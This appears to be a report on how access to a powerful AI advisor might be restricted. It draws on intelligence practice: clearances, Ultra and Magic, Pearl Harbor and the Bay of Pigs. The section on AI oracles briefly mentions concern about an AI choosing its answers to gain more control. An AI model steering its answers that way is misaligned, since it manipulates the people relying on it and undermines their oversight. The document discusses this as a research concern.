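# Restricting Access to a Powerful AI Advisor: Lessons from Intelligence Agencies and Classified Programs

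## The problem of an advisor that only a few may consult

Some AI models can give advice that their makers, or a government, judge too powerful for general use. Whoever controls such a model must decide who may use it, what they may ask, and what they may do with the answers. These decisions became a practical matter in 2026. Anthropic lets only approved organisations use its Claude Mythos models, and a US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models for 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

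Governments have faced the same problem for decades with codebreakers, intelligence analysts and secret panels of scientists. These are all restricted advisors, meaning sources of analysis, human or machine, that only approved people may consult. Restricted advisors are subject to three kinds of rules. An access list is the set of people or organisations approved to consult the advisor or read its output. A query rule determines which questions an approved user may ask, and on what grounds. An output rule determines who may see, repeat or act on an answer.

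Suppose a company has an AI model that is very good at finding weaknesses in industrial software, and an engineer at a city waterworks wants to know whether an intruder could take control of the pumps. If the waterworks isn't on the access list, the engineer can't ask the model.

Suppose the city waterworks is on the list of approved users. Its engineer asks about the pump controller by its product name, which covers every town that bought one. The query rule allows questions only about equipment that the user runs, so the request is blocked. The engineer then asks about only the city's own pumps and learns that the controller has a flaw and how an intruder would use it. The town downriver has the same controller, but the output rule forbids the engineer to share the answer outside the waterworks, so the engineer cannot warn the town.

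These rules are not equally easy to enforce. A guard or a login page can check an access list before anyone uses the advisor. To apply a query rule, a person or program has to read the question and often find out why it was asked. An output rule applies after someone has learned the answer, so enforcing it depends a good deal on whether that person keeps quiet.

### Clearance, need to know and compartments

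The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic US rules on official secrets. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". A security clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to see information up to one of these levels.

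To see classified information under the order, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that the person requires the specific information to carry out, or help with, a lawful government task. Somebody with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret documents. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) rules out rank, title or position as sufficient grounds for a need to know. When someone changes jobs and the need lapses, the security office cancels their access.

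The manual also expects people who already have access to acquire and pass on only what their assignment requires. Need to know therefore limits what they may look up as well as who gets access, so an approved user who looks something up out of curiosity has broken the rule.

Some secret information is kept in compartments, categories that each have their own access list on top of ordinary clearance. The main US system of compartments is called Sensitive Compartmented Information. *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, says the system covers intelligence about, or derived from, "sources, methods or analytical processes". This matters for restricted advisors because a compartment can protect a way of working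 out answers as well as the facts used.

To enter a compartment, a person needs a Top Secret clearance and a separate briefing for each compartment, called an "indoctrination," according to a Department of Defense training page. A security officer explains what the compartment protects and how to handle it. The newcomer signs a nondisclosure statement that binds for life and requires the signer to submit writings for review before publication. Officials keep the signed original for at least 70 years or until the signer dies.

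The executive order also allows special access programs for exceptional threats, with safeguards beyond those normally required for information at the same classification level. The few officials who can create these programs must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum", limit access to each to a reasonably small group, and review each one every year.

Under the output rules in the same order, anyone who summarises or paraphrases a secret document must carry its markings over to the new text, so an answer is as secret as the material it draws on. An agency can also mark its information so that recipients must ask before passing it to another agency. A compilation of facts that aren't secret can itself become secret if it reveals a connection that the separate facts don't. In principle, a government analyst could write something based only on newspapers and not be allowed to publish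 it.

Officials read and exchange much of this material on classified networks, which are closed off from the public internet. SIPRNET is a military network for lower levels of secrecy, and JWICS handles Top Secret and compartmented material. In the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, Suzanne White, then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described people using JWICS as their daily system because switching back and forth was a nuisance. JWICS began in the 1990s as a way to hold video conferences between the agency's headquarters and the Pentagon, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that it has grown to hundreds of thousands of users. With so many users, the protection of a particular document depends on how well the controls inside the network work.

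### How a question reaches the analysts, and how the answer comes back

When a cabinet secretary wants to know whether a foreign government will survive the winter, US intelligence agencies produce an answer in six steps, according to their public guide, *How the IC Works* (IC stands for Intelligence Community, the 18 organisations that do this work). First, policymakers settle which issues matter, and coordinators turn their concerns into requirements. Collectors then gather information from agents, satellites, intercepted signals or newspapers. Specialists decode, translate and sort it. Analysts weigh it and write an assessment, sometimes with alternative scenarios, which then goes to the secretary. The sixth step, evaluation, runs throughout. Real cases are less orderly, and an impatient policymaker may demand the raw reports before any analyst has weighed them.

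Military users often start with a request for information, which can be anything from a spoken question to a formal document. The U.S. Air Force's *Intelligence Analysis Production and Requirements Management* (2016) lists commanders, units at any level, national policymakers and other intelligence organisations as possible requesters. Officials use an online system to validate many of the formal requests and assign them to an analysis centre. The analysts may adapt existing work, do new analysis, or ask for more intelligence to be collected if they lack the material. The answer might be a published study, or a quick word telling a pilot on the way to the aircraft where a threat has moved. Commanders use such answers before, during and after an operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes intelligence staff estimating what an adversary can do, warning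 of changes, and afterwards assessing the damage to targets.

The most senior officials often get their answers in person. The President's Daily Brief is a secret digest that goes to the president and a few senior officials, and the CIA's *A Day in the Life of a PDB Briefer* follows one of the people who deliver it. The briefer has chosen the items by 4am. From 5am, the analysts who wrote them come in to coach the briefer, who usually knows only one or two regions well. The briefing begins at 8am, and the briefer writes down any question the reader asks so that it can be answered by the next session. In a CIA description of the whole intelligence cycle, the last step is returning to the policymaker who asked the original question, who may well have another.

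A question put to human analysts passes through many people, who can ask why the requester wants to know, point out that it is a bad question, or add a warning that the written answer lacks. They can also steer what the requester sees. A president who shows interest in a topic one day may well get more on it the next, whether or not the topic deserves it.

### How the rules fail

The first failure most people think of is a leak. The executive order uses the term "unauthorized disclosure" for any communication or physical transfer of classified information to someone not entitled to it, whether that is a friend or a newspaper. In the invented example, the engineer would leak the flaw either by posting it online or by telephoning the town downriver.

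Even when every secret is kept, analysis can be politicized, meaning bent towards what its readers want or what suits their politics. A superior may pressure an analyst, or the analyst may know without being told which answer will be welcome. The second case is harder to prove afterwards because there is no order to find.

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drive to agree, which suppresses doubts and alternatives. Restricting who may see a plan plausibly makes groupthink worse, because fewer people can object to the plan and those left out may include the ones who know the subject best.

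People can also break a rule while believing they are following it. An official may misread which searches the rule permits, or a technician may build a system that applies it wrongly. Auditors struggle to catch these violations because everyone involved will sincerely report that they complied.

Access can also be restricted so tightly that people who need an answer never get it, as happened to the town downriver. The officials who write secrecy rules know about this danger. ODNI requires agencies to protect intelligence in a way that still "facilitates responsible sharing", and its *ICD 906*, a directive on its most tightly controlled programs, calls for protections that reflect the need both to safeguard the information and to allow appropriate access.

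When lives are in imminent danger, an agency head or deputy may also authorise disclosure to people who would not normally qualify. The ODNI directive reserves this for cases with too little time for the normal channels, generally under 12 hours. The agency must disclose as little as possible, remove what it can about sources, and tell the originator within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits. These provisions help only if someone who holds the answer realises that an outsider needs it, because the outsider can hardly ask for information without knowing that it exists.

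The remedies conflict. Cutting an access list should reduce leaks, but it also removes possible dissenters and leaves more people without answers they could have used.

### An AI that only answers questions

AI safety researchers use the term "oracle" for an AI confined to answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defined it as an AI that acts in the world only by giving answers, and concluded that even this narrow arrangement presents considerable difficulties. The main one is that people act on the answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pointed out that an AI sealed off perfectly in every other way would still affect the world through its answers.

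A toy market in their paper illustrates this. One company would earn a profit of 6 if the oracle made no prediction. When the oracle publicly predicts 6, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 7.8 instead. The two researchers made up the formula behind that number, so it is not evidence about real companies, but it shows how publishing a forecast that would otherwise be correct can make it wrong.

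Much of the concern is about an AI that chooses its answers to gain more control. But an advisor's answers can influence events without any such motive, and this is true of human advisors too. A government that is told a rival is about to attack may mobilise its army, and the rival will see the army moving. An access list limits how many people see an answer, but it doesn't weaken the answer's effect on those who do, and they may be the people with the most power to act on it.

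### What declassified cases can show

The cases in this report fall into eight groups, six from intelligence history and two from the restricted AI models of 2026. Each involves a restricted advisor, and the public record on each is detailed enough to work out what the rules were and what people did under them. The cases also tested different restrictions, such as limits on who could read and use an answer in wartime codebreaking and limits on what an official could ask in searches of US surveillance databases.

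Cases like these are good for tracing causes. With enough documents and testimony, a historian can establish who saw a plan, who should have seen it but didn't, and how a draft changed after a particular meeting. That is enough to show that a type of failure can happen, and often which rule failed.

Historical cases are much worse for judging how often a rule fails, because failures reach the public record more readily than successes. Leaks appear in the press, and disasters lead to inquiries that publish documents, but nobody has a reason to write about an output rule that people obeyed for thirty years. Secrets also take a long time to be released. Under the executive order, an official who can't set an earlier date marks a document for release after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough, and papers that would expose a human source can stay closed for longer. An answer classified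 in December 2026 might become public in 2036 or in 2051. Agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement for historians in the meantime, but they decide which historians to admit.

Suppose the public record contains ten serious leaks from compartments. That is a terrible result if twenty compartments existed over the period, but a very good one if there were five thousand. Outsiders generally don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

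## Who could read decoded enemy messages: Ultra and Magic in the Second World War

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, read many of the radio messages German forces enciphered with the Enigma machine. The Allies called this intelligence Ultra. American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic messages and called that intelligence Magic. Germany or Japan could have cut off the intelligence by changing its ciphers, so every extra reader added to the risk of losing it. Generals in the field still received Ultra, under elaborate rules, but few people outside Washington saw Magic before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

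### One message and its route

Early one morning during the campaign in north-west Europe, an American tactical air command (a force of aircraft supporting a ground army) learned from Ultra that the Germans had gathered many vehicles in woods near Marburg. By the end of the day, its pilots claimed to have destroyed more than 400 of them. This account comes from the US Army's review of Ultra in its field commands, now among the records of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

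German radio operators sent messages in cipher, and Allied listening stations copied them down. In Hut 6 at Bletchley Park, codebreakers worked out the Enigma settings and recovered the German text. Staff in Hut 3 repaired garbled passages, translated the text, added notes on obscure terms and chose which commands should receive it, but they left forecasts to others.

Bletchley Park then enciphered the English version and sent it by radio to a Special Liaison Unit. This was a small detachment, usually with a British majority, that lived beside the headquarters it served but took its orders from Bletchley Park's director. No one else at the headquarters held the cipher. Units with armies had to use one-time pads, sheets of random characters that the operators used once and threw away. The rule dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun an army's headquarters, and the Army's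 reviewers thought it out of date by 1944. A crew with a cipher machine could handle at least three times as many messages, so the rule gave the slowest service to the forward headquarters, which needed the fastest.

An officer of the unit usually delivered messages four times a day and brought the most urgent ones at once. An American specialist, known as the Ultra representative, signed for each message and later destroyed it or returned it to the unit for destruction.

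The Marburg message went straight to the air command's chief of staff and its head of intelligence. They ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command redirected fighter-bombers already nearby. If the Germans wondered how the Americans had found them, the reconnaissance flight would explain it.

### Joining the access list

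The regulations of March 1944 granted access to Ultra mostly by post. In an American army headquarters, the list began with the commander, the chief of staff and the heads of intelligence and operations. Commanders who wanted to add someone outside the listed posts had to apply to London or Washington and give reasons. Nobody below army level normally saw Ultra. The US Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), which oversaw American codebreaking, reprinted the regulations after the war in its collection of wartime rules, *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (COMINT is communications intelligence).

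Newcomers went through an indoctrination much like the one for today's compartments. They learned what the source was and signed a form saying they understood the penalties for breaking secrecy during or after the war. Officers who left the post lost their access and signed again. The regulations advised against moving them anywhere the enemy might capture them. The War Department (1943) agreed with the British that Americans who helped to break German ciphers in Britain could transfer elsewhere only for very urgent reasons.

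Job titles were a poor guide to who needed Ultra. Several representatives found that their headquarters had given access to people who had little use for it, while the officer who chose bombing targets or the head of the section that tracked enemy units might still not have it. The reviewers recommended starting with only the commander and the head of intelligence, then adding others after watching who did what. The rules for the Pacific and Asia in the War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) partly addressed this by stating that nobody could claim Ultra "solely by reason of the post which he holds".

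In 1940, the British first tried to hide the fact that they were reading Enigma by disguising decoded messages as reports from secret agents, according to *Source Protection* (2022), by a former historian of GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later described the results in an account recorded by USCIB, the US communications intelligence board. Some officials knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed it, and were dangerous because no one could hold them to rules they had never been told. Unimaginative officials believed the disguise and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". Labelling the messages Ultra let readers know how far to trust them, and gave the authorities a list of people to hold responsible.

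### Acting on a message without exposing it

Recipients could discuss Ultra only with people they knew to be on the list. They could not carry a message out of the headquarters or forward it. If they thought another command needed it, they had to ask the liaison unit to arrange for that command to receive it. A summary that drew on Ultra generally fell under the same restrictions as the original message.

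Commanders still had to tell their corps and divisions where to fight. They could turn Ultra into an ordinary order, provided that a German who captured it could not work out where the information had come from. The order could never contain the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship that only Ultra had revealed. Before attacking a specific target, the commander had to send reconnaissance or, under the Pacific rules, arrange other suitable camouflage. Under the British regulations that the War Department accepted in 1943, a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

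Hiding the source of the intelligence took some ingenuity. In March 1945 a German commander's refusal of a request for ammunition revealed that two factories made all the medium howitzer shells for the Western Front. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours, and bombed at least two similar sites nearby so that its choice of targets would look less well informed. The US Navy gave its submarine hunters in the Atlantic estimated positions of German submarines, supposedly calculated from bearings on their radio signals. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had some new long-range detector. Sometimes no special cover was needed, as when Allied aircraft were already attacking villages behind the front every day and an attack on one more would not look suspicious.

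People who did not know about the decoded messages had to take conclusions drawn from them on trust. The French First Army fought under an American army group that used Ultra, but French officers could not know that the source existed. The Americans estimated that the Germans facing the French had about a quarter of the French army's strength, while the French believed the Germans had four times their strength. The French protested indignantly for about six months. They eventually accepted the American estimates, but until then they had no way to tell a well-founded estimate from a careless one.

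### The specialist at headquarters

General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, created the job of the American representatives in a letter to General Dwight Eisenhower on 15 March 1944. He wanted an officer at each command to "evaluate Ultra intelligence", present it in a usable form, combine it with other sources, and advise on using it without endangering the source. In all, about 28 officers did this work in Europe. Only two were regular soldiers, and the largest group had been lawyers.

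Their day centred on a morning briefing of 15 to 30 minutes for the officers on the list. A few made their briefings somewhat theatrical at first to keep the generals interested. Because the briefers were on loan to the headquarters rather than part of it, they could more easily enforce the rules on officers who outranked them.

The reviewers concluded that commanders got more from Ultra as a check on other intelligence than as a separate source of targets. When the US Ninth Army set out to capture Brest, its estimates of the German garrison were 50% too low. The Ultra representative told the general so, a count of prisoners confirmed this within a week, and the Ninth Army was receptive to Ultra from then on. In Normandy, a captured German pilot gave his base as Essay. An intelligence officer who had never heard of Essay, and was not on the Ultra list, recommended bombing Lessay. The Ultra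 representative remembered messages placing German fighters at Essay and showing that the Germans had ploughed up the field at Lessay. A photographic flight found the right airfield and two others, and the Allies attacked all three the next day.

The representatives found it hardest to stop generals from using Ultra without cover. The reviewers wrote that a commander responsible for winning a battle might find the temptation "well-nigh irresistible". Daily reminders didn't fully solve the problem, and one representative put up a poster summarizing the regulations in five precepts. Nobody could check every order and conversation. The reviewers thought perfect security was impossible but found substantial security fairly easy to achieve.

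These judgments are probably somewhat too favorable, because the reviewers worked mainly from informal reports that the representatives wrote after Germany's defeat, largely about their own work. All ten of the cases chosen as typical are also successes. The complaints about temptation and badly chosen recipients are more convincing, since the representatives had less to gain by making them up.

### What Washington kept from Hawaii

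On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces that were supposed to protect it. Neither was on the distribution list for Magic, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

An August 1946 paper in the CIA's files lists the decoded messages that later caused the most argument. In one, the "berthing" plan, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which parts of Pearl Harbor. In the "deadline" messages, Tokyo gave its negotiators in Washington until late November to reach an agreement. A 14-part message that arrived on 6 and 7 December broke off the talks. Other messages showed Japanese diplomats destroying their codes and confidential papers.

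Hawaii received some warning. On 27 November the Navy sent Kimmel a "war warning", though it named places in South-East Asia as the likely targets. In early December the Navy told him that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning codes. But he and Short received only conclusions and fragments, and never the berthing message.

Marshall seems not to have realised how little Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, was getting. In a 1945 affidavit quoted by Station HYPO (2018), a naval history site, Marshall said he had understood that Short was receiving some of this intelligence through facilities in his own command. Stations on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, did intercept Japanese diplomatic messages, but they had no machine for reading Purple, the cipher that carried the most important ones. Marshall was one of the few people who read Magic, yet he was wrong about who else could read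 it. Secrecy made his mistake harder to discover because the subject was unlikely to come up in ordinary correspondence.

The US government examined the Pearl Harbor disaster at least ten times. The first inquiry, in January 1942, accused Kimmel and Short of dereliction of duty. The joint congressional committee of 1945 and 1946 reduced the charge to errors of judgment and also blamed the Army and Navy departments in Washington, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser recounts. A Pentagon review by Dorn (1995) again found that both men had made errors of judgment.

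In passages that USCIB reprinted, the congressional committee's majority harshly criticized officials for valuing the secrecy of the codebreaking above the information in the Magic messages, and for leaving many policymakers in Washington ignorant of the most relevant facts about Japan. The majority thought a careful paraphrase could have protected the source. It also pointed out that the government already trusted many technicians, translators and clerks with Magic, and could surely have trusted its own senior officials.

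It is unclear whether Kimmel and Short would have done better with the messages. Kimmel told the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period* inquiry in 1944 that no intelligence available to him had given reason to expect an air attack on Pearl Harbor. His defenders can point to the berthing message, which looks very much like preparation for one. But the joint defence plan for Hawaii already ranked air attack as the top threat, and the Navy had rehearsed such a raid in its annual exercises since 1928. The diplomatic traffic also contained little military information.

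The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the best-known argument for doubt in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). The true warnings, which she called signals, reached Washington mixed with far more irrelevant and misleading material, which she called noise. The signals look obvious only to someone who already knows that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan's consuls were also reporting on ships in other ports. The officials who read Magic expected war, but most expected it to begin somewhere else.

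That is a good reason to doubt that two more readers would have prevented the disaster, but they might still have made a difference. An official in Washington saw the berthing message as one item of Japanese espionage among many, whereas Kimmel would have been reading about his own ships. Even a paraphrase might well have led him to send out more patrols or keep more guns manned, though nobody can say whether that would have been enough. Soon after the attack, the Army and Navy changed their rules on circulation, and by 1944 Marshall was sending trained officers into the field to explain decoded messages to the generals.

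### The Midway leak

In June 1942 the US Navy defeated a Japanese fleet near Midway Atoll, largely because its codebreakers had partly read Japan's naval code and knew the attack was coming. On 7 June, as the battle was ending, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known of the plan in advance and printed a detailed breakdown of the Japanese force. Papers in Washington, New York and San Francisco also carried the story.

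The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been aboard a Navy ship in the Pacific. Naval investigators traced his details to a secret dispatch, according to an official memorandum published by the National Security Archive (1942), a research group that collects declassified documents. They also found that the story's Washington dateline was false and that the story had come from the *Tribune*'s Chicago offices. Johnston did not mention codebreaking, but a Japanese officer who compared his list with the fleet's real orders could have inferred it.

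President Franklin Roosevelt was furious, and the History News Network reports that he wanted Marines to occupy the *Tribune*'s building. A grand jury heard about 13 witnesses that August and declined to indict anyone. According to the National Security Archive (2017), officials doubted that the *Tribune* had knowingly done wrong, and the Navy refused to allow public testimony in case it alerted Japan that its codes were compromised. *Time* magazine found the case odd at the time, because Japan already knew where its own ships had been and the government would not say what other secret the paper had given away.

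The Navy could not punish the leak without making it worse, because the investigation became public news and drew attention to a story that Tokyo might have missed. It is uncertain whether anyone there read the story at the time, but Japan did not conclude that the Americans were reading its naval messages. In April 1943, American fighters used a decoded naval message to intercept and shoot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet.

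### When the source went quiet: the Ardennes

On 16 December 1944 the German army attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg, and surprised the American troops holding it. The Allies suffered about 70,000 casualties and their timetable was set back by four to six weeks, according to *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 lecture by Forrest Pogue, who had written the US Army's official account.

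The Germans had prepared under strict radio silence, and nearer home they could also use telephone lines. With so few messages to work on, Bletchley Park broke the main German army key in the west only three times in November, according to a 1945 history by its own analysts, which the former GCHQ historian quotes in *Records and Memory* (2025). None of the army messages gave any sign of the attack.

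Other evidence did point to the attack. Pogue had an assistant go through the intelligence reports of every unit from September to the day of the attack, and was astonished at how good a picture they gave, with information from prisoners, patrols, spies and aircraft. Intelligence staffs had explained the pieces away. They took German units entering the area for replacements, and a new tank army for a reserve to meet the Allies' own next offensive. They read orders to save petrol as a sign that the Germans were running out, when the Germans were storing it for the attack. Pogue thought the staffs made these mistakes because they believed that "if an attack was imminent" Ultra would have revealed it.

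One Ultra representative had written in a report for the Army's review that it was easy to make the mistake of letting Ultra replace the tedious work of weighing other evidence. The way headquarters used Ultra probably encouraged this. Staffs had learned to throw out reports that Ultra contradicted, and they could easily start ignoring reports that it didn't confirm. But Ultra relied on radio messages, so it couldn't confirm an operation that the enemy was planning by telephone.

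Bletchley Park also failed to pass on its suspicions. Neil Webster, who worked on the patterns of German radio traffic, recalled reading a message that set up a new network for armoured divisions and ordered them to keep silent. He wanted to tell Hut 3 that it looked like preparation for an attack, but his unit met and decided against it because they would look silly if they were wrong. A Hut 3 officer later told him that people there already had suspicions but thought Eisenhower's headquarters should draw the broad conclusions, because it had all the sources. Eisenhower's staff did not conclude that the Germans were preparing an attack.

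Webster wrote this about forty years later, and his colleagues' history from 1945 is much less dramatic, though they did conclude that intelligence staffs ought to know about gaps in radio traffic and codebreaking. In *Records and Memory*, the GCHQ historian goes further and calls need to know, when applied thoughtlessly, a "pernicious drag" on intelligence work, because it stops analysts from understanding what people earlier in the chain have produced. A general who learned that Bletchley Park had broken the main army key only three times in a month would have had good reason not to feel reassured when it reported nothing.

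Historians still disagree about how much warning Ultra gave of the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. Ralph Bennett, who had drafted Ultra signals in Hut 3, believed they contained enough for field commanders to have recognised that it was coming. The GCHQ historian objects that Bennett had seen only Hut 3's output and had never weighed it against other sources. The National Archives' *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* (1944), which the head of Britain's secret service submitted twelve days after the attack, drew its indications from Ultra, so the signs were there for people who knew what to look for. Pogue doubted that more Ultra would have saved the US First Army. Its head of intelligence distrusted outside sources and had absorbed his Ultra representative into his ordinary staff, so the representative lost the independence that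 others in that role valued.

### Why the secret lasted

The public learned about Ultra in 1974 from a book by Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the Special Liaison Units. By then the Allies had kept the secret for over three decades.

Control of the channel probably did the most to protect the secret. Messages reached a headquarters through a single unit, which logged each copy and made sure it was destroyed. Headquarters below army group could not keep any original messages. An officer who turned against the war could have revealed that the source existed, but could not have carried away its archive the way insiders with access to digital networks later could.

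The short list of readers only partly explains why Ultra stayed secret. Around 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park by early 1945, and any of them might have talked, but they had strong reasons not to. They shared an enemy with the people who gave them orders, many had relatives at the front, and few can have suspected that the secrecy was covering up a wrong. The short duration of the work also helped. Most messages lost their value within days, and the war with Germany ended about five years after the first regular breaks, so no one had to resist the temptation to act on Ultra for a whole career.

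The Allies were lucky that Germany kept trusting Enigma, since no rule could guarantee that it would. The U-boat command had evidence of a problem but blamed the wrong cause.

After the war, people who had read the decoded messages kept quiet even when silence hurt them. General Edwin Sibert, who had been head of intelligence for the American army group in the Ardennes, was upset by the pages that blamed him in the official history Pogue was writing. When Pogue visited his headquarters in Washington, Sibert asked about his clearance, decided it was too low, and said that he himself would face a court martial if he explained. He would say only that some information had stopped coming. Pogue guessed that it had come from spies, and in 1954 he published a deliberately vague sentence about it.

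## Excluding the experts: the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the rival team of 1976

On 17 April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had recruited, trained and armed them. Castro's forces defeated them by 19 April and took most of them prisoner. The CIA also employed analysts who followed Cuba closely and could read secret reports about it, but the officers running the invasion did not ask them whether it would work. These analysts worked for the same director as the planners, whereas Kimmel, at Pearl Harbor, had been thousands of miles from the people who read Magic.

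Two inquiries followed. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, examined his own agency. General Maxwell Taylor led a committee for President John F. Kennedy. Its other members were the president's brother Robert, CIA director Allen Dulles, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who had reviewed the plan. Dulles and Burke were therefore judging events they had taken part in.

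### Who knew

The CIA had separate branches for secret operations and for analysis. Richard Bissell ran the operations side, where the Cuba project grew from 40 people to 588. Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs and a few senior officials at the State and Defense departments knew the plan, but Robert Amory, who ran the analysis side, had no official knowledge of it.

Part of the reason was habit, Amory (1966) explained in *Robert Amory, Jr. Oral History Interview*. The CIA's earlier coups in Iran and Guatemala had involved few Americans, and the agency had told as few people as possible. He also thought that Bissell, a friend, was secretive by nature and wanted "all the reins in his own hands". Bissell borrowed some of Amory's staff and swore them to secrecy, but they told Amory roughly what was happening. Amory, who knew something about amphibious warfare, was the duty officer the day before the landing.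 He had told Dulles that he knew about the operation and asked what to do if anything came up. Dulles replied that it was none of Amory's concern. Amory came in, read the cables from places such as Uruguay and Nigeria, and went home to play five sets of tennis.

The Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that drafted the agencies' formal joint judgments, also did not know that the CIA was preparing an invasion that depended on a Cuban revolt. On 27 January its chairman, Sherman Kent, sent Dulles a memorandum arguing that Castro's control would probably tighten faster than his popularity fell, according to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation. The board doubted that Cubans were eager to revolt.

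The exclusion was incomplete. Around the start of February, the planners briefed Admiral Wright of the estimates office as part of an internal review. Abbot Smith, also of that office, wrote to Dulles in February about how other countries would react to certain American actions against Castro, according to a list of documents in the State Department's *February 1961*. But foreign reactions were a much narrower question than whether the landing would succeed.

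Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk to let the bureau's Cuba specialists study the plan. Rusk refused because the plan was too secret, Hilsman recalled in *To Move a Nation* (1967).

The secrecy rules kept information from people working on the invasion who needed it. Kirkpatrick (1961), in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*, found that the head of the project's own intelligence-gathering section could not enter its war room and had no clearance for aerial photographs. Nobody at the Miami base had that clearance either, though the base was running agents into Cuba. The rules also failed to keep information from people who did not need it. One radio operator inside Cuba knew about almost every paramilitary operation there, and rumours of boat movements spread through Miami within days.

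### What the excluded people could have tested

A unit of four officers inside the project's military section interpreted the intelligence. They received reports from across the government and wrote the intelligence annexes for each version of the plan. Kirkpatrick thought officers working day and night to prepare an invasion could hardly judge its prospects objectively. He believed this arrangement strongly influenced their conclusion that the landing would set off a popular uprising.

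Much depended on that conclusion, because the exiles faced an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000. In mid-March the planners estimated that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a well-armed force that gained a foothold. Their planning paper of 11 March counted about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other active opponents. By 12 April the figure had become "nearly 7,000 insurgents", though Kirkpatrick suspected that this included civilians who merely disliked Castro. He found no intelligence showing that significant numbers would or could join the invaders. Castro's police arrested tens of thousands of suspects after the first air raids, and the CIA had not told its contacts in the resistance when to expect the landing.

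Dulles later disputed part of this. Vandenbroucke's *Confessions of Allen Dulles* describes drafts in which Dulles insisted that the planners had never promised an immediate uprising, only that revolts might follow once the exiles held a solid beachhead. But those revolts would also have depended on how many Cubans would take the risk and whether the police could stop them, questions Kent's board had considered in January.

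The planners also assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could retreat to the mountains and fight as guerrillas. This was at least plausible at the original landing site near Trinidad, a town close to the Escambray mountains. The fallback made the plan easier for Kennedy to accept, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the Cuba documents in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. In March he asked for a less conspicuous landing, and the planners moved it about 100 miles west, to a swamp with an airstrip. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the men could still disappear into the countryside. Bissell answered that the CIA would have to withdraw them.

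The Taylor committee nevertheless concluded that the guerrilla option had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials when they approved the operation. The Joint Chiefs also said afterwards that they had counted on it. Perhaps officials didn't take in Bissell's answer, or had become so used to the idea that they didn't notice when the new site ruled it out. An analyst with a map and no part in the earlier meetings would probably have noticed the problem.

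The third assumption was that the United States could deny involvement. American newspapers had reported on the training camps for more than three months, and Kirkpatrick called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion". Keeping up the pretence weakened the invasion. The exiles flew old B-26 bombers because better aircraft would have looked American. On 16 April Kennedy took Rusk's advice to postpone a second raid on Castro's airfields. Rusk offered to let Bissell and General Charles Cabell, Dulles's deputy, telephone the president, but they declined. Castro's remaining planes sank two ships the next day. The exiles ran short of ammunition, which Taylor's committee, formally the Cuba Study Group (1961), identified as the immediate cause of defeat. Kirkpatrick warned against blaming the defeat entirely on the postponed raid, since Castro's forces might well have crushed even a successful landing.

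The planners did use one estimate from Amory's analysts, which found that Castro's hold on Cuba was getting stronger. Bissell repeatedly quoted it to Kennedy as proof that the United States had to act now or lose its chance. The same finding was also a reason to doubt that Cubans could rise up, but the analysts were not in the room to point this out.

### Janis's explanation

Irving Janis became interested in the Bay of Pigs when he read an account of Kennedy's White House and wondered how such capable people had agreed to such a bad plan. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he attributed the decision to a drive to agree, which he called groupthink.

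Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a cohesive group, one whose members value belonging to it. The risk increases if the group is cut off from outside experts, its members have similar backgrounds, its leader pushes a favourite option, or it has no habit of working through alternatives methodically. Stress also increases the risk, especially after a recent failure or when nobody can see a better choice than the leader's.

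He listed eight symptoms. Members believe the group is invulnerable and take its morality for granted. They explain away warnings and see their opponents as too evil or weak to take seriously. They keep their own doubts quiet, treat others' silence as agreement and pressure dissenters to conform. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome information.

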